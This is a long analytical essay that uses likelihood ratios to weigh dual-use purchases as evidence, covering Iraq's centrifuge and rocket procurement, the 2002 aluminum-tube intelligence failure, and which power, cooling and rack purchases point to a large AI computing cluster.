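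After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had used flow-forming machines for a revived centrifuge program. It concluded that Iraq had lost the ability to do that kind of work, partly because of inspections and partly because Iraqis had damaged machines while moving them to avoid air strikes. Iraq's purchases in the 1980s were therefore poor evidence even of what it could do in 2002.

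### A rocket machine in Brazil

H+H sold its first machine in early 1984 to Brazil's naval commission, to make rocket parts. It came with fittings for tubes 123, 170 and 200 millimeters in diameter. When Hinze visited the site near São Paulo in 1987, he found workers trying to make 200-millimeter centrifuge rotors from maraging steel on it. He told them H+H had not delivered the machine for that project.

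They could not get the walls even enough. According to exportcontrols.info, the machine worked very well for rockets, which allow much larger errors. H+H later tested maraging steel on one of its own machines and concluded that its rollers were not precise enough for rotors. Hinze believes Brazil switched to carbon fiber in the late 1980s.

This account depends largely on Hinze, whom a German court later convicted of export violations and who had reason to present the new use as Brazil's idea. If he is right, the 1984 order accurately described one use and contained no sign of the rotors, a use the buyer added within three years.

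H+H's other early customers included Avibras, also in Brazil, and buyers in the Soviet Union, Taiwan, Egypt and India. According to exportcontrols.info, its exports to these countries were for rockets or missiles. This is a small sample from one company whose founders already had contacts in arms factories, so it leaves out firms that make wheels or hydraulic cylinders. Still, it suggests that a seller in this trade would deal with far more rocket makers than centrifuge builders.

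### Mandrels, metal and training

Other items in an order can narrow the possible uses. The mandrel is usually the most useful, because each one fits a single inside diameter or a narrow range of diameters. An analyst can compare that diameter with those of known centrifuges and of the rockets the country makes, much as analysts did in the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes.

Buying maraging steel is also informative because few ordinary products need it, but it is less informative than its reputation suggests because missiles sometimes need it too. Walter Busse, the German engineer who advised Iraq on steel rotors, had made maraging steel tubes for missiles before he worked on centrifuges. Iraq also mixed missile and centrifuge work. In mid-1989 it ordered about 300 maraging steel forgings from a Yugoslav company, using steel supplied by Nassr, which also ran the rocket factory. After the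 war, the United Nations recorded that Iraq had declared about 96 tonnes of maraging steel, most of a 100-tonne purchase, but the tonnage alone could not show how much Iraq meant for centrifuges.

Aluminum was even more ambiguous. Iraq could have made either rotors or rocket bodies from its stockpile of 120-millimeter aluminum shafts, and only the finished tubes showed which it was making. The Iraq Survey Group established that Iraq used the shafts for its 81-millimeter rockets in the months before the 2003 invasion. Iraqi engineers first tried to extrude the tubes, but their press was too weak for the alloy. They then ran two flow-forming machines continuously and made about 50 tubes a day, rolling them slightly too wide and machining them down to size.

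Buyers often need training too. H+H's first contract for the rocket factory included it, so a training clause does little to distinguish a centrifuge program from a rocket program (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The questions trainees ask are more revealing. In exportcontrols.info's *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s*, an expert who advised Iraq recalls being asked how to avoid imbalance while flow-forming steel tubes, how to balance the tubes afterwards, and how to press metal end caps into them. Together, these questions fit a centrifuge rotor much better than a rocket. But only the supplier's staff hear them, and Iraq secretly bought half of H+H on the day it signed the first contract.

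### From the machine to the mandrel

The formula from the tubes case can also be used to estimate how much evidence a mandrel purchase adds. Suppose officials suspect a country that makes artillery rockets of hiding a centrifuge program. Let r be the chance that its rocket factory buys a mandrel within ten years, and c the chance that a centrifuge program would. The likelihood ratio is [r + (1 − r)c] / r. The figures are illustrative.

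| What the country buys | r | c | Likelihood ratio | A 5% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flow-forming machine | 60% | 80% | 1.5 | 7% |
| The machine and a rotor-sized mandrel that also fits one of its rockets | 30% | 50% | 2.2 | 10% |
| The machine and a rotor-sized mandrel that fits none of its known products | 2% | 50% | 26 | 57% |

A flow-forming machine alone is weak evidence of a hidden weapons program, because a rocket factory would probably buy one anyway. A mandrel that fits both a centrifuge rotor and a rocket adds little. The evidence becomes much stronger only when analysts can rule out the country's other products, so they need a good list of its rockets and their dimensions.

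The chance c falls from 80 to 50 percent when the order includes a mandrel, because a careful program might make the mandrel itself or buy it from another company. A machine ordered without a suspicious mandrel is therefore only modestly reassuring. If Brazil did make 200-millimeter rocket parts, its order resembles the middle row, since the seller understood all three fittings to be for rockets.

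### Capacity and use in other machine tools

Lathes and milling machines are even more ambiguous, because they can cut almost any shape. *Matrix Churchill Group*, from exportcontrols.info, describes a British toolmaker that Iraq secretly controlled from 1987. By the end of 1992, inspectors in Iraq had found 150 of its machines and linked 50 of them to the missile program.

The inspectors also graded machine tools as "key", "useful" or "general purpose", according to how useful they would be to a revived nuclear program. Of 15 Matrix Churchill machines on one list, they rated 13 as key or useful for making centrifuge parts. Yet few if any of the company's machines had been part of the centrifuge program before the war. The grades measured what Iraq could have made with the machines and were a poor guide to how it had used them.

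Matrix Churchill's own workshop held better evidence of use. In 1989 and early 1990 the company made more than 600 centrifuge components there, covering over 30 different parts, from drawings that Iraq supplied. Anyone with the right expertise could have identified the drawings. Items sold with a machine can also point to a specific use. A British intelligence official testified that the machines Iraq bought had other uses, but that "accompanying computer software and cutting tools were specific to arms manufacture".

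A machine's limits can sometimes rule a use out. In 2002 Iraq's atomic energy commission gave an Iraqi military company a filament winding machine, which wraps fiber around a form to make a tube. The company planned to repair the machine and build a copy, and the former head of the centrifuge program chaired the committee that chose a builder, which looked suspicious. However, the machines under development could wind nothing narrower than 500 millimeters, and Iraq's earlier carbon fiber centrifuge rotors were about 145 millimeters wide. The 500 millimeter size suited a missile called the al Fat'h. The Iraq Survey Group had limited information, which it could not confirm, that the machines might have been used for a missile only 150 to 200 millimeters across. That would have weakened the argument against a centrifuge use.

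Iraq's Rotating Machinery Department also sought, but never received, a balancing machine, which every centrifuge program needs. The specification called for handling parts of up to 500 kilograms, far heavier than a rotor. The Iraq Survey Group thought it unclear whether the machine could balance rotors at all, though it might have helped Iraq keep up the necessary skills.

### Whether a sale should raise an alarm

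One reason to treat machine tool purchases as an alarm is that they can come early in a program. In late 1988 Iraqi officials debated whether to perfect a centrifuge before ordering the equipment to mass-produce it. They ordered the equipment first, partly because waiting would give Western intelligence agencies more time to notice and interfere. A government that ignores machine purchases and waits for more diagnostic ones may discover a program too late.

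Flow-forming machines are useful for missiles as well as centrifuges. The American control list has a separate entry, reproduced in Base's *ECCN 2B109*, for those that can make missile motor cases. Germany would have learned about Iraq's missile program if it had checked H+H's claim to be exporting equipment for milk and oil separators. When H+H staff recommended a nearby maker of separator parts to the visiting Iraqis, the head of the delegation laughed and said he knew of the company but had decided not to contact it.

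The case against an alarm is that the ratio for a machine alone is close to 1 and that officials have limited time. Germany's licensing office had fewer than 100 employees, none with missile expertise, for about 100,000 applications a year, or at least four per employee every working day. Flagging every machine would have made the few important cases hard to find. An alarm can also mislead if officials ask only whether a machine could make rotors, because most of these machines could. *Case Study* blames that question for the error over the aluminum tubes.

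Britain knew from informants inside Matrix Churchill that many of the company's exports were for arms factories, and it approved them anyway. It wanted to protect the informants and learn more about Iraq's military industry, and it feared losing business to other European countries. Selling a machine and watching where it goes can show what it is for, which the sale alone may not, but it also gives the buyer the machine. exportcontrols.info argues that Britain should never have granted many of the licenses, and that officials did not appreciate how far Iraq's nuclear program had advanced.

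Both views can be right, because "alarm" covers actions with very different consequences. Let p be the probability of a hidden program, M the harm from missing one and F the harm from acting against an innocent buyer. Acting makes sense when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when the odds of a program, p/(1 − p), exceed F/M. The Nuclear Suppliers Group applies a similar idea when it tells members to refuse sales that carry "an unacceptable risk of diversion", since a risk can be unacceptable even when diversion is unlikely.

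Suppose a needless inquiry does one-hundredth as much harm as a missed program, and refusing an honest buyer does a quarter as much. Officials should then ask questions once the probability of a program passes about 1 percent, and refuse the sale only above 20 percent. If they start with a 5 percent suspicion, they should already be asking questions before the country orders anything. The machine alone raises the probability to 7 percent, which does not justify a refusal, but the mandrel that fits no known product raises it to 57 percent, which does. If they start at 0.2 percent, the machine alone raises the probability to about 0.3 percent, too low even for an inquiry, and the mandrel raises it to about 5 percent, enough for an inquiry but not a refusal.

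## How much do several ambiguous purchases and signs of concealment add up to?

Officials rarely find evidence as strong as a mandrel that fits a centrifuge rotor and none of a country's known products. More often, they have a list of purchases that each have an ordinary explanation, and must decide how strongly the whole list points to a hidden program. American intelligence agencies had such a list in October 2002. Besides the aluminum tubes, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* cites Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, high-speed balancing machines and machine tools as evidence that the country was rebuilding its enrichment program.

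### When likelihood ratios multiply

An analyst may multiply the likelihood ratios of several purchases if the purchases are independent both among countries with a program and among countries without one. Purchases are independent if learning of one does not change the chance of the next.

Suppose a country with a hidden centrifuge program has an 80 percent chance of buying each of five dual-use items, and a country without one has a 40 percent chance. Each purchase then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the purchases are independent, about 33 percent of countries with a program buy all five (0.8 to the fifth power), and so do about 1 percent of countries without one (0.4 to the fifth power). Buying all five has a likelihood ratio of 32 (2 to the fifth power), which raises the probability of a program from 5 percent to 63 percent.

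But ordinary purchases often come in groups. Suppose the 40 percent of innocent buyers are the countries that build missiles, and that a missile program needs all five items. Any innocent country that buys one item will buy all five, so the full list turns up in 40 percent of innocent countries instead of 1 percent. If centrifuge programs also buy the five as a set, 80 percent of them buy the full list, and the ratio is 80 to 40, or 2, the same as for one item alone.

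The general rule covers both cases:

**ratio for two items = ratio for the first × ratio for the second among countries that bought the first**

Most real lists fall somewhere in between, as in the middle row of this illustrative table.

| Link between the innocent purchases | Ratio for the first item | Ratio for each later item | Ratio for all five | A 5% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
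| None | 2 | 2 (80% against 40%) | 32 | 63% |
| A country that bought one item usually buys the next | 2 | 1.14 (80% against 70%) | 3.4 | 15% |
| A missile program buys all five | 2 | 1 (100% against 100%) | 2 | 10% |

The table is for officials who do not know whether the country builds missiles. If they know that it does, the list is even weaker evidence of a centrifuge program. Suppose a missile program buys each item 90 percent of the time and a centrifuge program 80 percent of the time. By the formula from the tubes case, each item has a ratio of about 1.09, and all five together about 1.5. American agencies knew that Iraq was building missiles, which according to *Case Study* was just about the only thing they got right.

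The political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) points out in *Why Intelligence Fails* that several reports with some chance of being right make a conclusion more reasonable, although many worthless reports are still worth nothing. Ten independent items, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, have a combined ratio of about 6. Errors in rating the items multiply in the same way. An analyst who expects to find a program, and so rates 20 worthless items at 1.2 instead of 1, will end with a ratio of about 38 in favor of a program.

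Repeated reports can also look like independent support. The presidential commission on the intelligence failure found that the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence articles the president receives each morning, made claims seem confirmed by returning to the same topic day after day, even when every report came from one source. Jervis adds that the CIA could describe the same human source differently from one report to the next, which led analysts to think they had more sources than they did.

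For example, the CIA received three reports in late 2001 and early 2002 that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger, all from the same foreign intelligence service. An analyst who gave each report a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiplied them would have gotten 27. The CIA later concluded that the reporting was based on forged documents. Reports drawn from the same documents count as one piece of evidence, or none if the documents are forged.

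### The other items on the 2002 list

Iraq's missile program could explain much of the 2002 list. *Case Study* reports that the sources on Iraq's magnet purchases, including its attempt to buy a production line, thought the purchases were probably for missiles. IAEA inspectors later found magnets that Iraq had acquired earlier in missile guidance systems and in ordinary products.

The estimate cited the production line's staff as evidence of a link to centrifuges, because many of them had supposedly worked in the old centrifuge program. They had actually worked on electromagnetic separation, a different enrichment method that uses magnets to sort beams of charged uranium atoms. Their background was some evidence of nuclear experience, but much weaker evidence of a centrifuge project.

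The agencies also confused two of Iraq's front companies. One, which had taken part in the first tube purchase, was looking for high-speed spin-testing machines, and the other, which had also sought tubes, was looking for balancing machines. Both kinds of machine are used to test fast-spinning parts. If the companies wanted the tubes and machines for one project, the machines are only as incriminating as the tubes, and if the tubes were for rockets, the machines probably were too. If the companies bought for many military factories, the shared buyers show very little.

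Most agencies thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear program around December 1998, when UN inspectors left. The State Department's analysts noted in dissent that Iraq had begun seeking machine tools and other industrial equipment well before that. They found these purchases troubling because the equipment could support a renewed program, but saw no clear link to one. A restart in late 1998 cannot explain why Iraq was already seeking the equipment, so the early orders have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for a restart.

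DOE rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the rest of the list. Both judgments could be right, since a country can run a centrifuge program and also buy tubes for rockets. But without the tubes, the case rested on the magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of nuclear staff, activity at suspect sites and the reports about African uranium. DOE conceded it had no evidence that the magnets were for a nuclear program, and nobody had shown that Iraq had received any of the dual-use goods it was seeking.

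The uranium reports seem to have mattered a good deal to DOE, which reasoned that any secret attempt to buy uranium would be a significant sign of a program. No other agency put much weight on them. Jervis found that a technical failure had kept DOE from receiving a CIA cable that discredited the claim. According to *Case Study*, the official who convened the agencies to settle the estimate questioned DOE about its reasoning at the meeting but still did not fully understand it.

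DOE may have had a simpler reason for its position. Its analyst at that meeting denied any political pressure but conceded to the commission that, with war approaching, the department had been reluctant to say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. The commission called DOE's position flawed.

The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the tubes and the rest of the list as evidence. Its analysts thought some of the goods were, by all indications, for missiles, and that others were ambiguous. They accepted that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep up its skills, but they did not think the evidence, taken together, made a compelling case for a full program. Their view was closest to what the Iraq Survey Group found after the invasion, though the group could not confirm even the limited effort.

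### Purchases that nobody saw

A list of suspicious purchases leaves out the ones that a program would need but that nobody has seen. Let p be the chance that officials would have seen a certain purchase if there were a program, and q the chance if there were not. Then:

**ratio for an absence = (1 − p) / (1 − q)**

The chance p that officials would see a purchase if a program existed depends on whether the program would buy the item abroad and whether officials would notice. If q, the chance of seeing such a purchase without a program, is close to zero, then seeing none multiplies the odds of a program by about 1 − p. When p is 5 percent, that factor is 0.95, which barely changes the odds. When p is 80 percent, it is 0.2, which cuts the odds to a fifth.

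The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Donald Rumsfeld liked to repeat as US defense secretary, is false when officials would probably have seen signs of a program if one existed. It is nearly true when they had little chance of seeing any. Jervis notes that Western intelligence missed a chemical weapons program in Albania and, for years, a biological one in the Soviet Union.

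American officials could see Iraq's purchasing fairly well, since they learned of the tube order before the tubes shipped. Besides the tube, each centrifuge needs two end caps, bearings at the top and bottom, a motor and a casing, so a plant with 10,000 machines needs 20,000 end caps and 10,000 of most other parts. According to *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, DOE's experts said that a real centrifuge project would have had to seek hundreds of thousands of specific components, but nobody had seen any such attempts.

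Multiplying the ratios for each missing part would be wrong, because one explanation could cover them all. Iraq might have made the parts at home, bought them through an undetected network, or planned to order them later. Suppose there was a 40 percent chance that one of these explanations was true, and that otherwise officials had an 80 percent chance of noticing each of three kinds of part. One missing kind has a ratio of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.52. Multiplying three of these gives 0.14. The correct figure is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2³, or about 0.40, because any of these explanations would account for all three missing kinds. An official who thought a program was 80 percent likely because of the tubes should have lowered that estimate to about 62 percent.

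That would have been a substantial correction, but intelligence agencies are badly organized to make it. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers to look for information on Iraq's weapons programs. Jervis thinks the officers were unlikely to press sources about what those sources had not seen, or to report that a well-placed source knew of nothing. During the Second World War, British intelligence avoided part of this problem by asking its agents neutral questions that did not reveal which German weapon it suspected.

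When inspections resumed in late 2002, finding nothing was again evidence against a program, but the inspectors had time to follow up only about half of the leads Britain gave them. If a program existed and was equally likely to be at any of those sites, finding nothing at half of them had a likelihood ratio of 0.5 at best, which would lower a 50 percent estimate to 33 percent.

Neither the American nor the British agencies revised their estimates, which Jervis (2017) calls a puzzle in *The mother of all post-mortems*. He suspects that American officers had realized the war would happen whatever they wrote and had stopped working seriously on the question. He offers the same explanation for Britain only as a conjecture.

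### The cover story

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. The Army's rocket specialists called this "a poorly disguised cover story" and reasoned that Iraq was using it because its nuclear plans had been exposed. The CIA told senior officials much the same and suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of disagreement among American agencies. *Case Study* concludes that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

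Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether it was building rockets or centrifuges, so its statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1. The analysts were right not to be reassured by it, but they should not have treated it as a sign of guilt or dismissed the physical evidence along with it. Iraq had declared its stock of identical tubes in 1996, five years before the disputed order.

A disguise could explain why the new tubes matched the old ones, but only if Iraq was willing to build its centrifuges around the dimensions of an existing rocket. If only one program in 20 would have accepted such a poor rotor for a disguise, the chance that a centrifuge program would place this order (c in the tubes case) was at most 5 percent. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, also told American investigators that rockets would have been a poor cover because Iraq had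 trouble importing anything. He had reason to deny a program, but the tubes were banned whatever their use.

The error becomes clearer if we consider what an analyst should expect before a search. Suppose an analyst thinks a program is 50 percent likely, sees a 40 percent chance that a search will find something, and would then go up to 95 percent. To be consistent, the analyst must go down to 20 percent if the search finds nothing, because the two results have to average out to the starting estimate:

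0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%

If finding something and finding nothing would both raise the estimate, it was too low before the search. Some analysts did raise their estimate after searches found nothing. Jervis quotes a CIA memo on suspected biological weapons plants, according to which "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicate that the plants "are well hidden".

A program that hides perfectly would leave the same traces as no program at all, so everything an analyst observes has a likelihood ratio of 1. The analyst can still believe in such a program because of the prior odds, but cannot claim that the evidence supports it.

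### When secrecy is informative

Secrecy is evidence of a hidden program only if innocent buyers would be less secretive. Jervis notes that Iraq's buyers used front companies even for goods that had nothing to do with weapons, and sanctions gave its rocket makers a strong reason to hide their purchases. The use of a front company therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The degree of secrecy could still matter. Suppose 80 percent of nuclear orders and 30 percent of rocket orders are carefully hidden, and the rest carelessly. The likelihood ratio in favor of a nuclear order is then about 2.7 (0.8/0.3) for a carefully hidden order and about 0.29 (0.2/0.7) for a carelessly hidden one.

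The State Department's analysts thought Iraq's tube buyers had paid unusually little attention to security and counted this against a nuclear purpose. DOE's analysts had noticed in April 2001 that Iraq was using several agents, asking suppliers in different places for quotes and haggling over the price. To them, this looked like an ordinary military purchase.

The majority instead took the same behavior as a sign of a nuclear purpose. It cited the shipments through intermediary countries and the agents' unusual persistence in approaching so many suppliers, a departure from Iraq's normal caution. Urgency could explain why Iraq would both hide the customer and take risks to find a seller, but a rocket order could also have been urgent, since Iraq's old tubes were corroding.

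### Were the prior odds wrong, or the weighing of evidence?

Analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq, which had hidden a nuclear program before 1991 and obstructed inspectors for years. In *Case Study*, the commission led by Silberman and Robb criticized the agencies because the hypothesis that Iraq was still seeking nuclear weapons "hardened into a presumption" and analysts then demanded evidence that Iraq did not have such weapons. The commission did not fault them for the suspicion itself. An official who starts out 95 percent sure that a program exists needs evidence with a combined ratio of 1 to 19 to get down to 50 percent, and a few missing orders are not strong enough evidence to do that.

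Jervis accepts that analysts were overconfident and treated Iraqi deception as a fact instead of testing for it. But he argues that even analysts who made no mistakes would have judged it likely that Iraq had active weapons programs, because that fitted its past behavior far better than the alternatives. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had such programs.

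In fact, Saddam Hussein wanted to persuade inspectors that he had disarmed while convincing Iran that he had not. Iraqi scientists could not account for missing anthrax partly because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid to tell him. Jervis doubts that anyone would have believed this explanation before the war.

He also thinks that relying on such background beliefs is legitimate. Intercepted orders to remove all traces of banned weapons from military bases would mean something very different if they came from Canada. But he criticizes the analysts for not realizing how much of their conclusion came from their expectations. They read an ambiguous item as suspicious because they already suspected Iraq, then counted the item as a new reason for suspicion, so they counted the prior odds twice.

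The illustrative figures below compare two ways of combining the nuclear evidence. The first column gives the ratios if each item is treated as separate and suspicious. The second gives the ratios after accounting for what the agencies knew, or could have known, about Iraq's rockets and missiles.

| Evidence | Each item separate and suspicious | Rockets and missiles taken into account |
|---|---|---|
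| Aluminum tubes | 16 | 1.3 |
| Magnets, balancing machines and machine tools | 8 | 1.3 |
| Secrecy | 2 | 1 |
| No orders for other centrifuge parts | 1 | 0.4 |
| All the evidence | 256 | 0.7 |
| A 20% suspicion becomes | 98% | 15% |
| An 80% suspicion becomes | 99.9% | 73% |

Nobody at the agencies multiplied ratios like this, and they had only moderate confidence in their conclusion. The second column is close to Jervis's point, since the evidence hardly changes the estimate and an official who starts out suspicious stays suspicious.

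For the nuclear program, though, the commission has the better case. In December 2000 the agencies still thought that Iraq did not seem to have taken major steps toward rebuilding its program, and *Case Study* calls the discovery of the tube order in early 2001 the critical moment in their change of view. Their weighing of that evidence changed their minds much more than Iraq's history did. Jervis himself thinks that if another analyst had handled the tubes, the CIA would probably have reached a nuclear assessment much like the State Department's. His argument is stronger for Iraq's weapons programs taken together, including the chemical and biological ones.

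It is also easy to judge the analysts by the result. Jervis remarks that if Iraq had turned out to have active programs, few people would have cared that the agencies had been too certain or had trusted bad sources. The agencies would have made the same errors and been right by luck.

Joshua Rovner (2012), then at the U.S. Naval War College, instead argues that pressure from policymakers led the agencies to turn worst-case scenarios into estimates. The commission found no evidence of political pressure, and Jervis points out that American agencies resisted strong pressure to link Iraq to al-Qaeda. But Jervis thinks the political climate discouraged analysts from reexamining their beliefs.

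If Rovner is right, officials let the harm of missing a program affect their estimate of whether one existed. That harm already lowers the probability at which it makes sense to act, so officials who also raise their estimate because they fear the worst case are counting the harm twice.

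## Which data-center purchases point to a large AI cluster?

As in the centrifuge cases, how strongly a purchase points to an AI cluster depends mostly on how many other buyers have a use for the same part. An AI cluster is a group of accelerators joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job, and most of what it needs also goes into ordinary data centers, factories and power grids. These other buyers are easier to count than buyers of ring magnets because research firms follow the data-center industry closely.

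A cluster whose computing equipment draws 100 megawatts (MW) can run about 78,000 H100 chips, since a server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (Pilz and Heim 2023, *Compute at Scale*). Newer chips do more per watt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, credits the Colossus 2 site in Memphis with 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, or almost 120,000 per 100 MW. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to the power use, so a 100 MW cluster needs a supply of 120 to 150 MW. A cluster of this size is modest for 2026, when the largest AI data center on Epoch AI's list, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of computing equipment.

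### How many other sites are that large?

Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW, and that 110 to 225 of these were above 100 MW. Both ranges are 70 percent confidence intervals and are probably too low, because data on companies' private sites and on China were poor.

The market-research firm Synergy Research Group counted 1,360 large data centers run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2025 (*Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*). The median American site of this type uses 209 gigawatt-hours a year, a constant draw of about 24 MW (*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, 2026). These companies' sites alone have probably pushed the number of data centers above 10 MW past the top of the 2023 range. By July 2026, builders had almost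 1,500 more large data centers in the pipeline, and 74 companies were building them in the United States (Synergy Research Group, *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon*, 2026).

Most data centers are much smaller than a large AI cluster. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) relies on a directory of 12,445 data-center clusters of all sizes. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled their own list of 9,946 sites and used public records of each site's power, rack density and cooling to identify those oriented toward AI. They expect 391 such sites by 2030, 4 percent of the list but 29 percent of its power capacity. The average AI site would then have about 124 MW and the average other site about 12 MW.

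Size is good evidence by itself. If half of the 391 AI sites exceed 100 MW, about 200 AI sites are that large. That is roughly as many as the 110 to 225 sites of that size that Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023, when only a small fraction of large data centers held big AI clusters. The comparison is rough because the two counts are seven years apart and ordinary sites have grown too. But it suggests that a data center known to draw 100 MW has roughly an even chance of being an AI site, compared with 1 in 25 for a data center of unknown size.

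Some large electricity users are cryptocurrency mines rather than data centers. These are warehouses full of computers that earn digital coins by repeating one simple calculation. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified 137 of them, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that they were in 21 states, mostly Texas, Georgia and New York. Their combined capacity was 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest had 500 MW. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) puts mining at 0.6 to 2.3 percent of American electricity use. EIA has since dropped its emergency survey of miners, so the count is getting old.

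*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce an international AI agreement, concludes that a utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but the load doesn't show that the site is an AI cluster. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night.

### Power equipment

Builders usually have to start by ordering transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. *The AI data center bill of materials*, by Shilen Jhaveri, who manages AI infrastructure projects at a technology company, gives typical waiting times of about 80 to 210 weeks for a large power transformer and 8 to 16 weeks for leading AI chips. A transformer order could therefore alert an analyst years before the chip order.

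A purchase of high-power transformers would be a very weak alert, because electric utilities need the same transformers to serve electric cars and heating. A 100 MW site might need three or four. American imports of them from China alone rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*.

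Switchgear, the cabinets of breakers and switches that route power around the site and cut off faulty circuits, takes 45 to 80 weeks to arrive. Factories, hospitals and grid substations all use it.

Some builders also buy gas turbines, because a new transmission line can take four to eight years while a turbine can be running within weeks of delivery. Utilities, oil companies and factories also buy turbines, and most large data centers do not. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that two-thirds of the giant sites proposed in 2025 would depend on the grid alone. If only a third of AI clusters buy turbines, the absence of a turbine order can lower the odds of a cluster by at most a third.

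Turbine orders may become stronger evidence of an AI cluster. Xie and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply a fifth of the electricity for American AI data centers by 2030, mostly from simple gas turbines. They expect it to grow in Texas from almost nothing in 2024 to 5.3 gigawatts. An ordinary data center that can wait for a grid connection has less reason to pay for its own power plant, so a turbine order is weak evidence for an AI cluster over another kind of data center.

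Backup power consists of batteries, which carry the load for the first few minutes of a power cut, and diesel generators, which take over after that. Hospitals, telephone exchanges and nearly all data centers buy both. Cryptocurrency miners mostly go without, because they lose only the hours of mining during a power cut. Backup power therefore helps to distinguish a data center from a mine, but not an AI cluster from a bank's data center.

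Public figures on most of this equipment are in dollars or megawatts, not units. MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) put the data-center capacity under construction worldwide in December 2025 at more than 47,000 MW, all of which needs transformers, switchgear and cooling. A 100 MW cluster would be about 0.2% of that capacity. Market research collected in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* values data-center power equipment at $35.1 billion in 2025 and cooling equipment at $13.2 billion in 2026.

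An equipment order also does not guarantee that a cluster will follow. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February. The orders may also come from more than one company. The research firm Dell'Oro reports that more developers now build "powered shells", buildings with an electricity supply and little else, and leave the tenant to buy the rest. An analyst who follows only the developer's purchases would see an empty building with a very large grid connection.

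### The cooling-tower example

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Chillers, which work like very large refrigerators, cool the water or air that carries this heat out of the building. Cooling towers then release the heat outdoors by evaporating water. Offices, hotels and hospitals also use chillers and cooling towers.

Koopmanschap and Barten use cooling towers to show how a facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents could stand out. Such a facility gives off around 10 MW of heat and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. At that scale, they write, builders use rows of tall towers on the ground or large water-cooled chiller plants.

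Few buildings that small have a cooling tower. EIA's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024), based on a 2018 survey, found them on about 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 200,000 square feet (about 18,500 square meters) and on about 43 percent of larger ones. If every cluster of this size had towers, the likelihood ratios would be:

**small building: 100% ÷ 3% ≈ 33**

**large building: 100% ÷ 43% ≈ 2.3**

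A small building that houses a cluster is therefore roughly 30 times as likely to have a tower as an ordinary commercial building of the same size. If an official initially put the chance that a small building housed a cluster at 5 percent, seeing a tower on it would raise that estimate to about 64 percent.

The ratio of 30 is approximate. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that some clusters use air-cooled chillers and need no towers. If half of them do, the ratio falls to about 17. The ratio would also be lower in an industrial district, because the survey left out factories, many of which have towers. But the EIA's 3 percent includes buildings with one small rooftop unit. A row of tall towers beside a small building must be much rarer, so the ratio for that arrangement is higher.

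The building's size affects the ratio more than any of these corrections, and the builder chooses that size. Ten megawatts in 2,000 square meters is 5 kilowatts per square meter, more than three times the median for large American data centers. At the median density, the same computers would need about 6,400 square meters, and towers are still rare in buildings of that size. But the median large data center building covers about 20,400 square meters, and towers are common at that size. Putting the cluster in a corner of a big warehouse would cut the ratio from about 33 to about 2.

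Cooling equipment does little to distinguish an AI cluster from other dense computing sites, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. A scientific supercomputer or cloud data center that draws 10 MW must remove as much heat as a 10 MW AI cluster, and it buys the same equipment to do it.

A blind search for cooling towers, like a search of customs records, would turn up mostly innocent buildings. If a country has 100,000 small commercial buildings and one of them hides a cluster, about 3,000 of the others will have cooling towers.

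Koopmanschap and Barten also looked at smaller clusters. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 MW, usually uses an air-cooled chiller. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings have central chillers, so the same arithmetic again gives a ratio of 33. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten reasonably call a chiller on a small or mid-size building unremarkable, since hospitals, hotels and supermarkets buy chillers of that capacity. The towers in the first example were suspicious because 10 MW is far too much heat for a building of 2,000 square meters, not simply because towers are rare. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling equipment resembles the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of commercial buildings, so the ratio is at most 2.3.

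### Racks, liquid cooling and networks

The equipment inside the building is more specific to AI. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), air alone cannot cool a rack (a cabinet of servers) that draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts. Many AI racks draw 60 to 120 kilowatts. At 120 kilowatts each, a 100 MW cluster fits in about 830 racks, while an ordinary data center with 10-kilowatt racks would need 10,000 for the same power. An order for several hundred racks above 60 kilowatts has few explanations other than AI and scientific supercomputing.

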